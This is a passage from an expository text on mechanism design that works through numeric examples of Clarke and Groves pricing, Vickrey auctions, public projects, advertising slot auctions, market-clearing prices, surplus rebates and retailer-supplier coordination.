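| Agent 2's net gain (total minus 12) | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Agent 3's net gain (total minus 11) | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Agent 2 still dislikes the shed, but her prices for the other two projects are just high enough to make her rank all three as the group does.

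An agent's prices depend only on her rivals' reports, so the price condition holds, and we have just shown that the best-buy condition holds too. By the taxation principle, these two conditions are enough to make the highest-total rule with these prices truthful.

The argument holds even if the rivals lie. R is then a sum of false numbers, but the agent's net gain is still her true value plus R minus a constant. If she reports honestly, the group chooses the alternative that maximizes this gain, so no other report can give her more.

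Ties are harmless here, though they can cause trouble for other price lists. If the shed and the garden had the same total, every agent would net the same from both, so each would get a best buy however the tie was broken.

Reporting values instead of willingness to pay doesn't change the prices either. Agent 1's values are all 2 higher than her willingness to pay, so both terms in her rivals' price formula rise by 2. The proof does need quasi-linear utility, since it assumes that an agent compares alternatives by subtracting each one's price from its value to her.

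### Using only the largest rival

With one rival, the price of an option is what that rival would pay to have her own favourite instead. With several rivals, the largest such amount may not be the right price. Using it for agent 1 would mean comparing the price list that agent 2 would set for her with the one that agent 3 would set.

| Agent 1's prices | Shed | Garden | Parking space |
|---|---|---|---|
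| If agent 2 were the only rival | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| If agent 3 were the only rival | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Correct prices | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The same method gives agent 2 prices of 4, 6 and 10. Agent 1 then chooses the shed, which nets her 3, and agent 2 chooses the garden, which nets her 1. Agent 3's prices are 7, 6 and 10, so she loses at least 4 whatever the group builds and loses least with the parking space. These prices therefore fail the best-buy condition.

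The faulty list ignores the other rival. Agent 3 would pay 6 to have the parking space instead of the garden, but agent 2 would pay 4 for the reverse. Together they would pay only 2 to have the parking space instead of the garden, so agent 1 should pay 2 for the garden. The faulty list's price of 7 for the shed is correct only by coincidence. It is agent 2's loss when the shed replaces the garden, which happens to equal the rivals' combined loss when the shed replaces the parking space.

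Adding the two single-rival lists works better. Agent 1's prices become 11, 6 and 4, each 4 above the correct price. An equal increase in every price doesn't change her best buy, and the same holds for the other two agents, so everyone still chooses the shed. But agent 1 now pays 11 for a shed worth 10 to her. The sum is too high because it measures every project against agent 2 having the garden and agent 3 having the parking space at the same time. Those favourites are worth 7 + 6 = 13 to them, while the most they can get together from any single project is 9.

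### Auctions of one item

In an auction of a single item, the largest rival bid sets the price. For example, three bidders might value a painting at 10, 7 and 5. Each alternative specifies who gets the painting, and a bidder's value for an alternative is zero unless it gives her the painting.

| | Bidder 1 wins | Bidder 2 wins | Bidder 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value to bidder 1's rivals | 0 | 7 | 5 |
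| Bidder 1's prices | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Bidder 2's prices | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bidder 3's prices | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Only one rival can have the painting, so each total contains at most one positive number, and the rivals' highest total is the highest rival bid. Bidder 1 wins and pays 7, the second-highest bid. Each of the other two would have to pay 10 to win, and they pay nothing when bidder 1 wins.

The formula also gives bidder 1 a price of 2 if bidder 3 wins, because the painting would then go to someone who values it at 5 instead of someone who values it at 7. An ordinary auction can ignore this price because bidders can bid only to win the item themselves, so bidder 1 has no way to make bidder 3 win.

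Vickrey arrived at this payment by a different route in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. In an open auction with rising bids, the bidding stops at about the second-highest value, because only one interested bidder remains. Vickrey looked for a sealed-bid procedure with the same result, and found it by having the highest bidder win and pay the second-highest bid. A bidder who bids below her value doesn't lower the price she pays if she wins, and she risks losing the item at a price she would have been willing to pay. If she bids above her value, the only extra auctions she wins are those in which the item costs more than it is worth to her.

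Vickrey also worked out how people would bid under the usual sealed-bid rule, where the winner pays her own bid. In equilibrium, when all values come from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, each of N bidders bids (N − 1)/N of her value, so each of three bidders bids two thirds of her value. When rivals expect different things of different bidders, the item may go to someone who values it less than another bidder does. The second-price rule lets each bidder consider only what the item is worth to her, which Vickrey thought would save "mental strain" and money spent on studying the market.

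According to Vickrey, charging the winner the third-highest bid would not improve on charging the second-highest, and the price lists show why. Under a third-price rule, a bidder's price for winning is the second-highest bid among her rivals. Suppose bidder 2 values the painting at 7 and her rivals bid 10 and 5, so her price is 5. If she bids honestly, she loses to bidder 1, but if she bids 11, she wins, pays 5 and gains 2. Her prices don't depend on her own report, but an honest report doesn't get her the outcome she prefers at those prices.

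The same reasoning applies to several identical items if nobody wants more than one. Suppose two identical prints go to the two highest of four bidders, whose values are 10, 7, 5 and 3. If either winner stayed away, the bidder with a value of 5 would get that winner's print, so each winner pays 5. Vickrey describes an open auction with the same result, in which bidding for m items stops at the (m + 1)th highest value and every winner pays that amount.

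### Public projects

Clarke's public goods differ from the yard because the group also has to pay for what it chooses. Suppose three neighbours are deciding how many street lamps to buy at 12 each. The table shows what each additional lamp is worth to each neighbour. Below that are the prices from Clarke's rule, which charges each neighbour the cost of the lamp minus what it is worth to the others.

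| | First lamp | Second lamp | Third lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ana | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Worth to Bea | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Worth to Cleo | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total worth | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Ana's price | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Bea's price | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Cleo's price | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The first two lamps are each worth more than 12 to the group, and the third isn't. Each neighbour, looking only at her own prices, also wants exactly two. Clarke presents it as a feature of the system that people who choose separately all choose the same quantity. Ordinary cost shares don't have this property. At a flat 4 per lamp, Ana would want two lamps, Bea would be indifferent about the second, and Cleo would be indifferent even about the first.

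The schedules guide the choice, but they don't collect enough money. Two lamps would bring in 8 from Ana, 4 from Bea and 2 from Cleo, a total of 14 against a cost of 24. Clarke therefore assigns everyone a share of the cost in advance, for example 4 per lamp. What Ana owes depends on how many lamps the group would buy if her demand were replaced with her share of 4. It would buy only one, because the total for the second lamp would be 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, less than its cost of 12. Ana therefore pays her share of 4 for the first lamp and the price on her own schedule, 5, for the second. Bea and Cleo owe 8 each, because the group would still buy two lamps if either one's demand were replaced with 4.

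Together they pay 25, which is the cost of 24 plus Ana's Clarke payment of 1. The second lamp costs Bea and Cleo 8 in shares but is worth only 7 to them, so Ana's demand makes them 1 worse off. Clarke showed that contributions always cover the cost and estimated that the excess would usually be tiny. Under some simplifying assumptions, the excess is at most 0.05% of the cost when there are more than ten participants and people's assigned and calculated prices typically differ by ten percent.

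When the only question is whether to build something, it is easiest to subtract each person's cost share from her benefit first. The problem then has the same form as the yard example with two alternatives. In an example from Bonanno, a project costs 10 and three people would pay 3, 2 and 5. Their stated benefits are −1, 8 and 3, which leaves −4, 6 and −2 after the cost shares. The rule is to build only if the total is positive, and here it is zero, so the project is not built. But the first person's rivals would together have gained 4 from building, so she owes 4. The third person's rivals would together have gained 2, so she owes 2. People can therefore owe money for stopping a project as well as for getting one built.

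Anyone can avoid this charge by reporting a benefit equal to her cost share, because her report then adds zero to the total and can't change the decision. But she may miss out on a gain by doing so. In another of Bonanno's examples, a project is worth 25 to a woman whose cost share is 5, and her rivals' reports add up to −15 after subtracting their own cost shares. If she reports 5, the group doesn't build and she gains nothing. If she truthfully reports 25, the group builds, and she is 5 better off after paying her share and a charge of 15.

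### Advertising slots

The generalised second-price auction failed the best-buy condition because it charged too much for the top slot. In the earlier example, advertisers 1, 2 and 3 value a click at 10, 4 and 2, and the top slot gets 10 clicks while the lower slot gets 9. Each alternative is a complete assignment of slots. Advertiser 1 cares only about her own slot, so her price list needs only one price per slot. To find a slot's price, we give her that slot and assign the other slots in the way that is best for her rivals.

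| Advertiser 1 gets | Value to advertiser 2 | Value to advertiser 3 | Rivals' total | Her price | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slot | 40 | 18 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Slot 2 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 18 | 90 − 18 = 72 |
| Slot 1 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 22 | 100 − 22 = 78 |

Slot 1 is now her best choice and leaves her with 78. Bidding 3 to get the lower slot, which left her better off under the generalised second-price rule, would leave her with 72.

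The two rules charge different amounts for the top slot. When advertiser 1 takes it, advertiser 2 moves down one place and loses one click, worth 4. Advertiser 3 drops off the page and loses nine clicks, worth 2 each. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule charges advertiser 1 the sum of these losses, 4 + 18 = 22. The generalised second-price rule charges her 4 for each of her ten clicks, or 40, as though advertiser 2 had lost all ten.

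With honest bids, the seller would collect 22 + 18 = 40 under Clarke prices and 40 + 18 = 58 under the other rule. But the other rule gives bidders a reason to bid below their values. If advertiser 2 bids 2.20 and the others bid their values, advertiser 1 pays 22 for the top slot, the seller collects 40, as under Clarke prices, and nobody can gain by changing her bid. Varian and Harris write in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that, in general, the two auctions should in theory raise about the same revenue in equilibrium.

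### When one price per item is enough

The seller could also have arrived at the advertisers' payments by offering every buyer the same prices, 22 for slot 1 and 18 for slot 2. Advertiser 1 prefers slot 1 at these prices. Advertiser 2 nets 18 from either slot, so she is content with slot 2. Advertiser 3 nets zero from slot 2 and would lose 2 on slot 1, so she is content to buy nothing. These are *market-clearing prices*, meaning that each buyer can have one of her favorite options at those prices without two buyers getting the same item, and every item with a positive price is sold.

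This works in every *assignment market*, in which different items are for sale and each buyer wants at most one. Many sets of prices may clear such a market. Here, prices of 30 and 25 would also clear it, and the highest clearing prices are 46 and 36. Leonard (1983), in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions*, proved that the lowest clearing prices equal the VCG payments and that charging them makes honest reports optimal. Su, Abernethy and colleagues (2016) recount this result in *A Descending Price Auction for Matching Markets*.

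An advertiser's Clarke payment can't be higher than the market-clearing price of her slot. Suppose advertiser 1 leaves and the slots are reassigned to maximize her rivals' total value. Her Clarke payment is the resulting increase in that total. At the clearing prices, each rival already had her best buy, so her new slot can't give her a larger net gain. The rivals' new total value is therefore at most their old net gains plus the prices of all the slots. Their old total value was those same net gains plus the prices of the slots they had, so the increase is at most the price of the slot advertiser 1 gave up. At prices of 30 and 25, for instance, the rivals gain 22 from her leaving, which is less than 30. By Leonard's result, the lowest clearing prices in an assignment market equal the Clarke payments.

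Demange, Gale and Sotomayor (1986), in *Multi-Item Auctions*, found an auction that reaches these prices step by step. It starts with every price at zero and looks for a group of items that is *over-demanded*, which means that more bidders want only items in that group than there are items in it. It then raises the prices of a smallest such group until demand changes. With the advertising slots, it goes as follows:

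1. At prices of 0 and 0, all three advertisers want slot 1, so only its price rises. Once it passes 2, advertiser 3 prefers slot 2.
2. When slot 1 reaches 4, advertiser 2 becomes indifferent between the slots. Neither slot is over-demanded by itself any more, but three advertisers still want two slots. Both prices now rise together.
3. At 22 and 18, advertiser 3 is just as happy with nothing, and the auction stops.

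Su and colleagues design an auction in which prices fall until they reach the highest clearing prices, because the lowest ones bring the seller little revenue. But if bidders reported their values and the seller charged the highest clearing prices, honesty would not be optimal. Advertiser 2, reporting her true value of 4 per click, would pay 36 for slot 2 and gain nothing. By reporting 3 instead, she would still get the slot and pay only 27.

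Even at the lowest clearing prices, each winner pays the price tag on her slot, but the advertisers' full lists of personal prices don't match the tags. Advertiser 2's own Clarke prices are 28 for slot 1 and 18 for slot 2, and advertiser 3's are 46 and 36. The tag of 22 on slot 1 partly reflects advertiser 2's own bid, so she couldn't get the slot at that price. If she outbid advertiser 1, the tag would rise to 28. Morimoto and Serizawa (2013) show that in assignment markets, even without quasi-linear utility, charging the lowest clearing prices is the only rule that is truthful, efficient and individually rational and never pays the losers.

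A single price per item can stop working once a buyer wants more than one. Suppose a seller has three identical crates of wine. Buyer A values her first crate at 10 and her second at 9, buyer B wants only one and values it at 8, and buyer C values her first at 6 and her second at 1. Total value is highest when A gets two crates and B gets one. Without A, C would have had two crates worth 7 to her, so A pays 7, or 3.50 per crate. Without B, C would have had one crate worth 6 to her, so B pays 6. No single price per crate gives both payments. At any price below 6, C would also want a crate, and the buyers would demand more than the three available.

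Vickrey also considered a more ambitious plan, in which a public agency would buy a commodity from all its producers and resell it on terms that made honest reports optimal. He saw it as a weakness of this plan that larger buyers would pay less per unit than smaller ones, and larger producers would receive more. In the wine example, A's first crate displaces only a crate worth 1, but her second displaces C's most valued one, worth 6.

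Common prices can also fail when items are useful only in combination. *Market Design for Capacity Sharing in Networks* (Amin, Jaillet and colleagues, 2023) studies travellers who form carpools and compete for space on roads with limited capacity. A traveller needs every road on her route, so a toll on one road affects the demand for others. If the network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side, and all travellers dislike sharing a car to the same degree, one toll per road can clear the market. The market outcome that is best for all the travellers then matches VCG. On other networks, tolls on single roads may fail, and the market may need a separate price for each route. If travellers differ in how much they dislike sharing, it may also need different prices for different groups.

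A common price fails in the yard for a more basic reason. All three owners get the same project, so they would all pay the same amount for the shed. The shed is worth nothing to agent 2, so under individual rationality that amount would have to be zero. But agent 1 has to pay 7, because otherwise she could impose the shed on her rivals even when they would lose more than she gains.

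## Choosing which alternative is free

Agent 1's Clarke prices are 7 for the shed, 2 for the garden and 0 for the parking space. Adding 5 to each would raise them to 12, 7 and 5. She would then lose at least 2 whatever the group built, but the shed would still be her best option.

Any other amount would do in place of the 5, as long as her own report can't change it. Write R(j), as before, for her rivals' total at alternative j. The highest-total rule stays truthful with every price list of the form

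t(j) = h − R(j)

where h can be a fixed number or can depend on her rivals' reports in any way at all. Her net gain from j is then p(j) + R(j) − h, which is the group total minus a number outside her control. That is all the earlier proof needed. Mechanisms that combine the highest-total rule with lists of this form make up the *Groves family*. The Clarke rule is the member with h = max R, which is 9 for agent 1.

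*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) considers a conglomerate whose head office divides a scarce resource among its divisions. Each manager knows how productive her own division is, and if she keeps only her division's profit, she may gain by misinforming head office. Groves adds to that profit what head office expects the other divisions to earn, and subtracts a fixed charge that works like a "franchise" price. Each manager then does best by reporting accurately, provided the others do. A share in the whole firm's profit would also give her the right incentives, but then one manager's bad decisions would cut everybody's pay. Under Groves's scheme, her pay depends on what the other managers report, but not on how well they run their divisions.

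The charge in that paper is a constant. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006) generalizes this by allowing an agent's charge to be any quantity she cannot influence.

The simplest choice is h = 0, so the mechanism pays each agent her rivals' total at the chosen alternative. In the yard, the three owners would receive 2, 12 and 10. Somebody would have to provide the total of 24, which is twice what the project is worth.

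### The zero-price lemma

The designer can raise h until the mechanism stops paying people. If she raises it too far, an honest agent may end up worse off than with her worst alternative for free. Ma and colleagues prove exactly how much room there is. Their lemma covers every truthful deterministic mechanism, not only the Groves family, and it assumes that an agent's willingness to pay is unrestricted, so that any row of non-negative numbers with at least one zero could be hers. Individual rationality and no subsidy then hold together exactly when every agent's price list, whatever her rivals report, meets two conditions:

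1. No price is negative.
2. At least one price is zero.

Suppose a list meets both conditions. Then no price is negative, so the mechanism never pays the agent. If she is honest, she gets the alternative she values most net of its price, which is at least as good for her as the free alternative. The free alternative is at least as good for her as getting her worst alternative for free, so individual rationality holds too.

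Suppose a list of prices breaks one of the conditions. An alternative that no report can get has an infinite price, so if the price of the garden is −2, some report gets her the garden. The mechanism then pays her 2, which is a subsidy. If instead every price is positive, as with 12, 7 and 5, an agent who doesn't care which project the group builds is willing to pay zero for all three and loses at least 5 whatever happens. This violates individual rationality, and the mechanism can't exclude her because her row of zeros is one of the possible rows.

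Under the highest-total rule, the free alternative must be the one the agent's rivals value most. Within the Groves family, an alternative's price is lower the more the rivals value it, so their best choice has the lowest price on the agent's list, and by the lemma the lowest price must be exactly zero. Therefore h = max R, which is the Clarke rule. The designer can't make the garden free for agent 1 instead, because subtracting 2 from every price gives 5, 0 and −2, and the mechanism would pay agent 1 to accept the parking space.

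The assumption of unrestricted willingness to pay matters here. If the designer knew for certain that agent 1 would pay at least 9 for the shed, she could add 2 to every Clarke price. The prices would become 9, 4 and 2, so no alternative would be free, and agent 1 could still always buy the shed without a loss. How much the designer can charge people therefore depends on what she knows about their values.

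### Walking away

Ma and colleagues also consider *voluntary participation*, a stronger condition than individual rationality, which requires only that at least one alternative cost an agent no more than it is worth to her. Under voluntary participation, an agent may leave the mechanism, pay nothing, and accept whatever the others choose without her. She will leave whenever she prefers that outcome, so the alternative the others would choose must be free to her.

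In the two-owner version of the yard, agent 2 would build the garden if choosing alone, and the garden is worth 4 to agent 1. Voluntary participation therefore guarantees agent 1 a net gain of at least 4, while individual rationality guarantees her only zero. The Clarke rule gives her the stronger guarantee because it charges her nothing for the alternative her rivals would choose.

Under other choice rules, one condition can hold without the other. Suppose agent 2 is a dictator who faces fixed prices of 0 for the shed, 3 for the garden and 0 for the parking space. She nets 0, 4 and 3, so she picks the garden and pays 3. Her price list passes the zero-price test. But if the other two owners would build the garden without her, she can stay out and get it for free. If every project can win without her, the same problem arises, under some set of reports, for any project that has a positive price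 and that she might still pick. Voluntary participation therefore allows only a dictator who pays nothing.

An agent who refuses to take part can still be harmed by the decision. If a homeowner's neighbours want a park on her land, they will pull down her house even if she refuses to take part.

### Returning the surplus

Clarke prices are never negative, so the mechanism never runs a deficit, and it collects a surplus whenever a pivotal agent has to pay. The three flat owners pay 7, 0 and 1, a total of 8 that goes to an outsider. The shed is worth 12 to them, so they are left with 4. Building the parking space without asking anyone's opinion would have left them with 9, and drawing lots among the three projects would have left them with 10.67 on average. *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, which uses another name for the mechanism, lists this waste first among five weaknesses.

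Rebating the 8 equally would give agent 2 a reason to overstate her value for the garden. Doing so can already add half a unit to agent 3's payment, and she would now get a third of that back. A rebate is a reduction in h, so it must not depend on the report of the agent who gets it.

Clarke proposed a rebate that meets this requirement. Before anyone reports, the government pays out the surplus it expects to collect. Nobody's report can change the rebate, but if the forecast is wrong, there is either money left over or a shortfall that somebody has to cover.

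Bailey (1997), in *The Demand Revealing Process*, calculates rebates from the reports themselves. The mechanism pays each agent 1/n of the surplus it would have collected without her, where n is the number of agents. The surplus in the yard would have been 4 without agent 1, 4 without agent 2 and 6 without agent 3, so the rebates are 1.33, 1.33 and 2. Together they return 4.67 of the 8 collected.

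These rebates can exceed what the mechanism collects. Suppose agent 1 wants only the parking space and would pay 6 for it, so that her row is 0, 0 and 6. The parking space now wins, and it would still win if any one owner were left out, so nobody pays anything. But the surplus would have been 4 without agent 1, as before, and also 4 without agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 are therefore each due a rebate of 1.33, which the mechanism has no money to fund. Bailey showed that such errors average out to zero and shrink with the square of the number of people.

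Cavallo requires that the mechanism never run a deficit. Each agent's rebate is 1/n of the lowest surplus that could arise from any report she might send. In the yard, this rule returns nothing, because agent 1 could bring the surplus down to zero by reporting 0, 0 and 6, and the other two owners could do the same with other reports. Cavallo proves that if agents may have any values at all, no efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism can return any of the surplus without sometimes running a deficit.

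In an auction of one item, the designer also knows that a bidder can't report that she would like somebody else to win, so she can't eliminate the surplus. The lowest surplus she can cause is the second-highest bid among her rivals. For the painting, which three bidders value at 10, 7 and 5, the rebates are as follows.

| | Value | Second-highest rival bid | Rebate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
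| Bidder 1 (wins and pays 7) | 10 | 5 | 1.67 | 4.67 |
| Bidder 2 | 7 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Bidder 3 | 5 | 7 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Each rebate is a third of a number that is at most 7, so the three rebates can't exceed the 7 that bidder 1 pays. Here they total 5.67. The amount not returned is 2/n times the gap between the second and third bids, where n is the number of bidders, and it shrinks toward zero as n grows. In one of Cavallo's examples, with two different goods and three bidders, the rule returns 9.67 of the 11 collected.

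No rule with the same guarantees can leave the bidders with more if it treats them all alike, but one that treats them differently sometimes can. Suppose the seller picks one bidder at random and pays her the full amount in the third column instead of a third of it. The seller then returns the whole 7 if the pick is bidder 3, though the average returned is still 5.67.

These rebates pay losers, so individual agents can now receive a subsidy, although the mechanism as a whole still runs no deficit. Mackenzie and Trudeau point out that the rebates also give bidder 2 a reason to envy bidder 3, who receives more money even though neither wins the painting. They look for auctions in which no bidder envies another, and study identical goods that a supplier has yet to produce, such as public housing. The bidders receive equal subsidies out of the auction's profit. These subsidies can be positive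 only if the units have at least three different marginal costs. The bidders' share of the profit must also depend on the bids, because a share fixed in advance would have to be zero to keep the auction truthful.

### Making the status quo free

People often have a right to keep things as they are. To respect it, the designer can put the zero at the status quo instead of at the rivals' best choice. If q is the status quo, then h = R(q) and the prices are

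t(j) = R(q) − R(j)

Suppose the yard already is a parking space and each owner is entitled to keep it that way.

| | Shed | Garden | Parking space | Net gain from the shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's prices | 7 | 2 | 0 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Agent 2's prices | −6 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Agent 3's prices | −7 | −8 | 0 | 2 + 7 = 9 |

The shed is still the best buy on every list. The parking space is worth 0, 3 and 6 to the three owners, so each ends up 3 better off than under the status quo. The group's total value rises by only 3, from 9 to 12, and each owner receives that full amount, so an outsider has to provide the other 6. With n agents, the deficit is always n − 1 times the joint gain.

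This baseline would protect the homeowner. Suppose her house is worth 80 more to her than a park would be, and the park is worth 60 to one neighbour and 40 to another. The neighbours pay 40 and 20 respectively for the park, and the owner receives 100. Her compensation is based on what her neighbours gain, not the loss she reports, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If she claimed a loss of 110, she would keep the house and miss out on a net gain of 20. But the neighbours' payments cover only 60 of the 100, so somebody else must pay the remaining 40.

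The same thing happens when one person sells to another. Suppose the seller's cost is 5, the buyer's value is 8, and either may refuse to trade. The buyer pays the seller's cost of 5, the seller receives the buyer's value of 8, and the mechanism is short by 3. Auctions usually run a surplus because bidders compete for the same thing, so each one's presence leaves the others worse off. A buyer and a seller need each other, so each one's presence benefits the other, and the mechanism has to pay for that benefit.

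Fees can sometimes eliminate the deficit. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, choose baseline values for each agent and shift her price list so that an agent with those values would be exactly as well off as with her outside option. Suppose everyone knows that the buyer's value is at least 6 and the seller's cost is at most 5. If the value is actually 8 and the cost 3, the unadjusted mechanism charges the buyer 3 and pays the seller 8. But every possible buyer would accept a price of 6, and every possible seller would accept 5. The designer can therefore charge each side 3 more, which turns a deficit of 5 into a surplus of 1.

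This doesn't work if the buyer's value and the seller's cost can both be anything from 0 to 10. A buyer with a value close to zero would lose from any fee, and so would a seller with a cost close to 10. Krishna and Perry prove that their version of the mechanism, with the best choice of baselines, raises more money on average than any other efficient and individually rational mechanism, including those in which honesty is optimal only on average. An efficient mechanism can therefore balance its budget only if theirs runs no deficit on average. With these wide ranges, theirs does run a deficit, so no rule can carry out every worthwhile sale without outside money. Krishna and Perry use the same argument to prove a similar result for public projects such as the island bridge.

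### A retailer and its supplier

A large retailer usually tells its supplier what to deliver and where, and the supplier bears the cost. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) uses VCG prices to let the two firms find a cheaper plan. In the paper's example, the retailer needs 40 units for customers in region 1 and 60 for region 2, and the supplier can deliver to either of two warehouses.

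| Cost per unit | Warehouse 1 | Warehouse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer, from the warehouse to region 1 | $1 | $2 |
| Retailer, from the warehouse to region 2 | $5 | $3 |
| Supplier, from its main site | $10 | $5 |
| Supplier, from a small site with only 10 units | $1 | $2 |

Each firm earns $2,000 before these costs. The retailer would like 40 units at warehouse 1 and 60 at warehouse 2, which costs it $220. This plan costs the supplier $610, because it must send 30 units from its main site to warehouse 1 at $10 each. Sending one of those units to warehouse 2 instead saves the supplier $5 and costs the retailer $1 more. The efficient plan sends all 30 to warehouse 2. The supplier saves $150, the retailer spends $30 more, and together they gain $120.

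The supplier's price for a plan is the extra cost to its only rival, the retailer, compared with the plan the retailer prefers. The retailer's preferred plan, which is also the status quo, is therefore free. The efficient plan costs the supplier $30, which covers the retailer's extra cost and leaves the retailer exactly as well off as before. The supplier keeps the whole gain of $120.

To get a share of the gain, the retailer can add an "activity fee" to every plan except the free one. The table shows the effect of a $50 fee.

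| Units to warehouses 1 and 2 | Retailer's cost | Supplier's cost | Price without fee | Price with fee | Supplier's profit with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | $220 | $610 | $0 | $0 | $1,390 |
| 30 and 70 | $230 | $560 | $10 | $60 | $1,380 |
| 20 and 80 | $240 | $510 | $20 | $70 | $1,420 |
| 10 and 90 | $250 | $460 | $30 | $80 | $1,460 |
| 0 and 100 | $260 | $470 | $40 | $90 | $1,440 |

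The supplier still chooses the efficient plan, which gains it $70 and the retailer $50. Bergemann and colleagues list the supplier's profits from the last four plans as $1,390, $1,440, $1,490 and $1,480 because they subtract only the $50 fee, not the full price. The supplier makes the same choice either way, but a move of only 10 units leaves it $10 worse off than the free plan when the full price is subtracted, and equally well off when only the fee is.

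Unlike the extra 5 on agent 1's list, the activity fee can affect which plan the supplier chooses. Agent 1 had to pay the 5 whatever the group built, so it couldn't affect what she wanted. The supplier can avoid the fee by staying with the free plan, and it will do so if the fee exceeds the most the firms can gain together. With a fee of $130, the efficient plan would cost the supplier $160 and save it only $150. The supplier would turn down every change, and the firms would lose the joint gain of $120. The fee works like a constant in the choice rule that favours the status quo, which the next section covers.

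The retailer has to set the fee without knowing the supplier's costs. Suppose it believes the joint gain is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. A fee of $100 then brings in the most on average. The supplier accepts it half the time, so the retailer expects $50. But the other half of the worthwhile changes never happen, so the two firms lose a quarter of the expected joint gain.

Bergemann and colleagues recommend testing different fees on different groups of suppliers over time. This is safe as long as a supplier's own choices don't affect its later fees. If they do, the supplier has a reason to reject plans it would otherwise accept, to make the retailer think the gains are small and lower the fee.

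The free plan can also be open to manipulation. Ordinarily, the retailer places an order and the supplier decides how much of it to deliver. If the baseline accounted for expected shortfalls, the supplier could threaten to deliver less. The retailer's ordinary plan would then look worse, making every other plan cheaper for the supplier. Bergemann and colleagues assume in their baseline that the supplier would deliver the full order, and they leave open how to design a more realistic baseline that suppliers can't manipulate.

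So far only the supplier has had a reason to be honest. The retailer calculates the prices from its own costs, and it can earn more by overstating how much it likes its preferred plan. The activity fee is in effect such an overstatement. To make both firms truthful, an outsider would have to run the mechanism and give each firm its own price list with the status quo free. The supplier would pay $30, as before, and the retailer would receive $150, the amount the change saves the supplier. The outsider would run a deficit of $120, which again equals the joint gain because n − 1 is 1 when there are two firms.

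The budget theorem in Bergemann and colleagues' paper has a sign error. It gives the condition for a deficit as a total transfer of zero or more, but the paper counts payments from the firms as positive, so a deficit requires a negative total, as in the example, where the total is 30 − 150 = −120. The second half of the theorem, which compares the firms' joint profit with and without coordination, is correct.

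The deficit depends on the retailer's right to its preferred plan. Under the Clarke rule, the retailer's free plan would instead be the one its rival, the supplier, likes best. Among plans that deliver 100 units, that is the efficient plan. The retailer would neither pay nor receive anything, and the supplier would still pay $30, leaving the outsider a $30 surplus. But the retailer would be $30 worse off than if it had placed its usual order, so it would have no reason to take part.

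## How far the choice rule fixes the prices

If agents may have any values at all, the choice rule fixes the difference between any two finite prices on an agent's list. A designer can move the whole list up or down, as in the last section, but she can't make the shed slightly more expensive relative to the garden without also changing which project the group builds.

### Why the gaps can't vary

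The argument comes from a lemma in the appendix of Ma and colleagues' paper. For agent 1, the rivals' totals are 2 for the shed, 7 for the garden and 9 for the parking space.

1. Consider only reports in which she values the shed and the garden so highly that the parking space can't win.
2. Among these reports, the highest-total rule builds the shed if she would pay more than 5 extra for it, and the garden if she would pay less than 5 extra, because her rivals put the garden 5 ahead. This is the *switching point*.
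3. Suppose the shed costs her 6 more than the garden. If she would pay 5.5 extra for the shed, the rule builds it, but at these prices she would rather have the garden. She can get the garden by claiming a smaller difference.
4. Suppose the shed costs her only 4 more. If she would pay 4.5 extra for it, the rule builds the garden, and she gains by exaggerating.

Only a difference of 5 removes both temptations, and the Clarke prices of 7 and 2 do differ by 5. The same steps work for any two alternatives that an agent can obtain under any truthful rule:

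t(a) − t(b) = the extra value for a over b at which the rule switches from b to a

Under the highest-total rule, the switching point is R(b) − R(a). Two truthful payment rules for the same choice rule can therefore differ only by an amount added to every price on an agent's list, which may depend on her rivals' reports. Individual rationality and no subsidy together require the lowest price to be zero, which fixes the added amount. So the Clarke rule is the only payment rule that meets both conditions and makes the highest-total rule truthful.

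Economists knew the result for the highest-total rule long before this lemma. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that the Groves family contains every efficient mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy, provided that agents may have any values. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that this holds on any "smoothly connected" domain, where any possible valuation can change smoothly into any other without leaving the domain. Every convex domain qualifies, so the theorem still applies if the flat owners may report only numbers from 0 to 100, or if bidders in an auction care only about what they win themselves.

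This makes it much easier to search for mechanisms with other good properties. When Mackenzie and Trudeau looked for their envy-free auctions, they knew every candidate belonged to the Groves family, so they only had to find the subsidies.

### When possible values have gaps

Steps 3 and 4 rely on an agent whose extra value for the shed lies between the switching point and the proposed price difference. If the designer knows that no such agent exists, she has some freedom in setting the prices.

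Suppose a seller's cost is 5 and she wants to sell exactly when the buyer's value is higher. She knows the buyer is either an amateur, who values the item at 3 or less, or a professional, who values it at 8 or more. The switching point is 5, but every price between 3 and 8 produces the same sales and gives the buyer no reason to lie. A seller who charges 8 earns 3 more per sale than one who charges 5.

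*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) works out how to raise the most revenue from an efficient mechanism when the possible values have gaps like this. In its "allocation-wise" Groves mechanisms, the amount added to the price can depend on the chosen allocation. In the example, the seller adds 3 to the price of a sale and nothing to the price of no sale, whereas an ordinary Groves mechanism must add the same amount to both.

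### Weights and constants

The highest-total rule treats every agent and every alternative alike, but truthfulness doesn't require that. An *affine maximiser* gives each agent a nonnegative weight k and each alternative j a constant C(j). It scores each alternative by multiplying each agent's willingness to pay for it by her weight, then adding up the results and the constant. It chooses the alternative with the highest score. The designer must set the weights and constants before she sees any reports.

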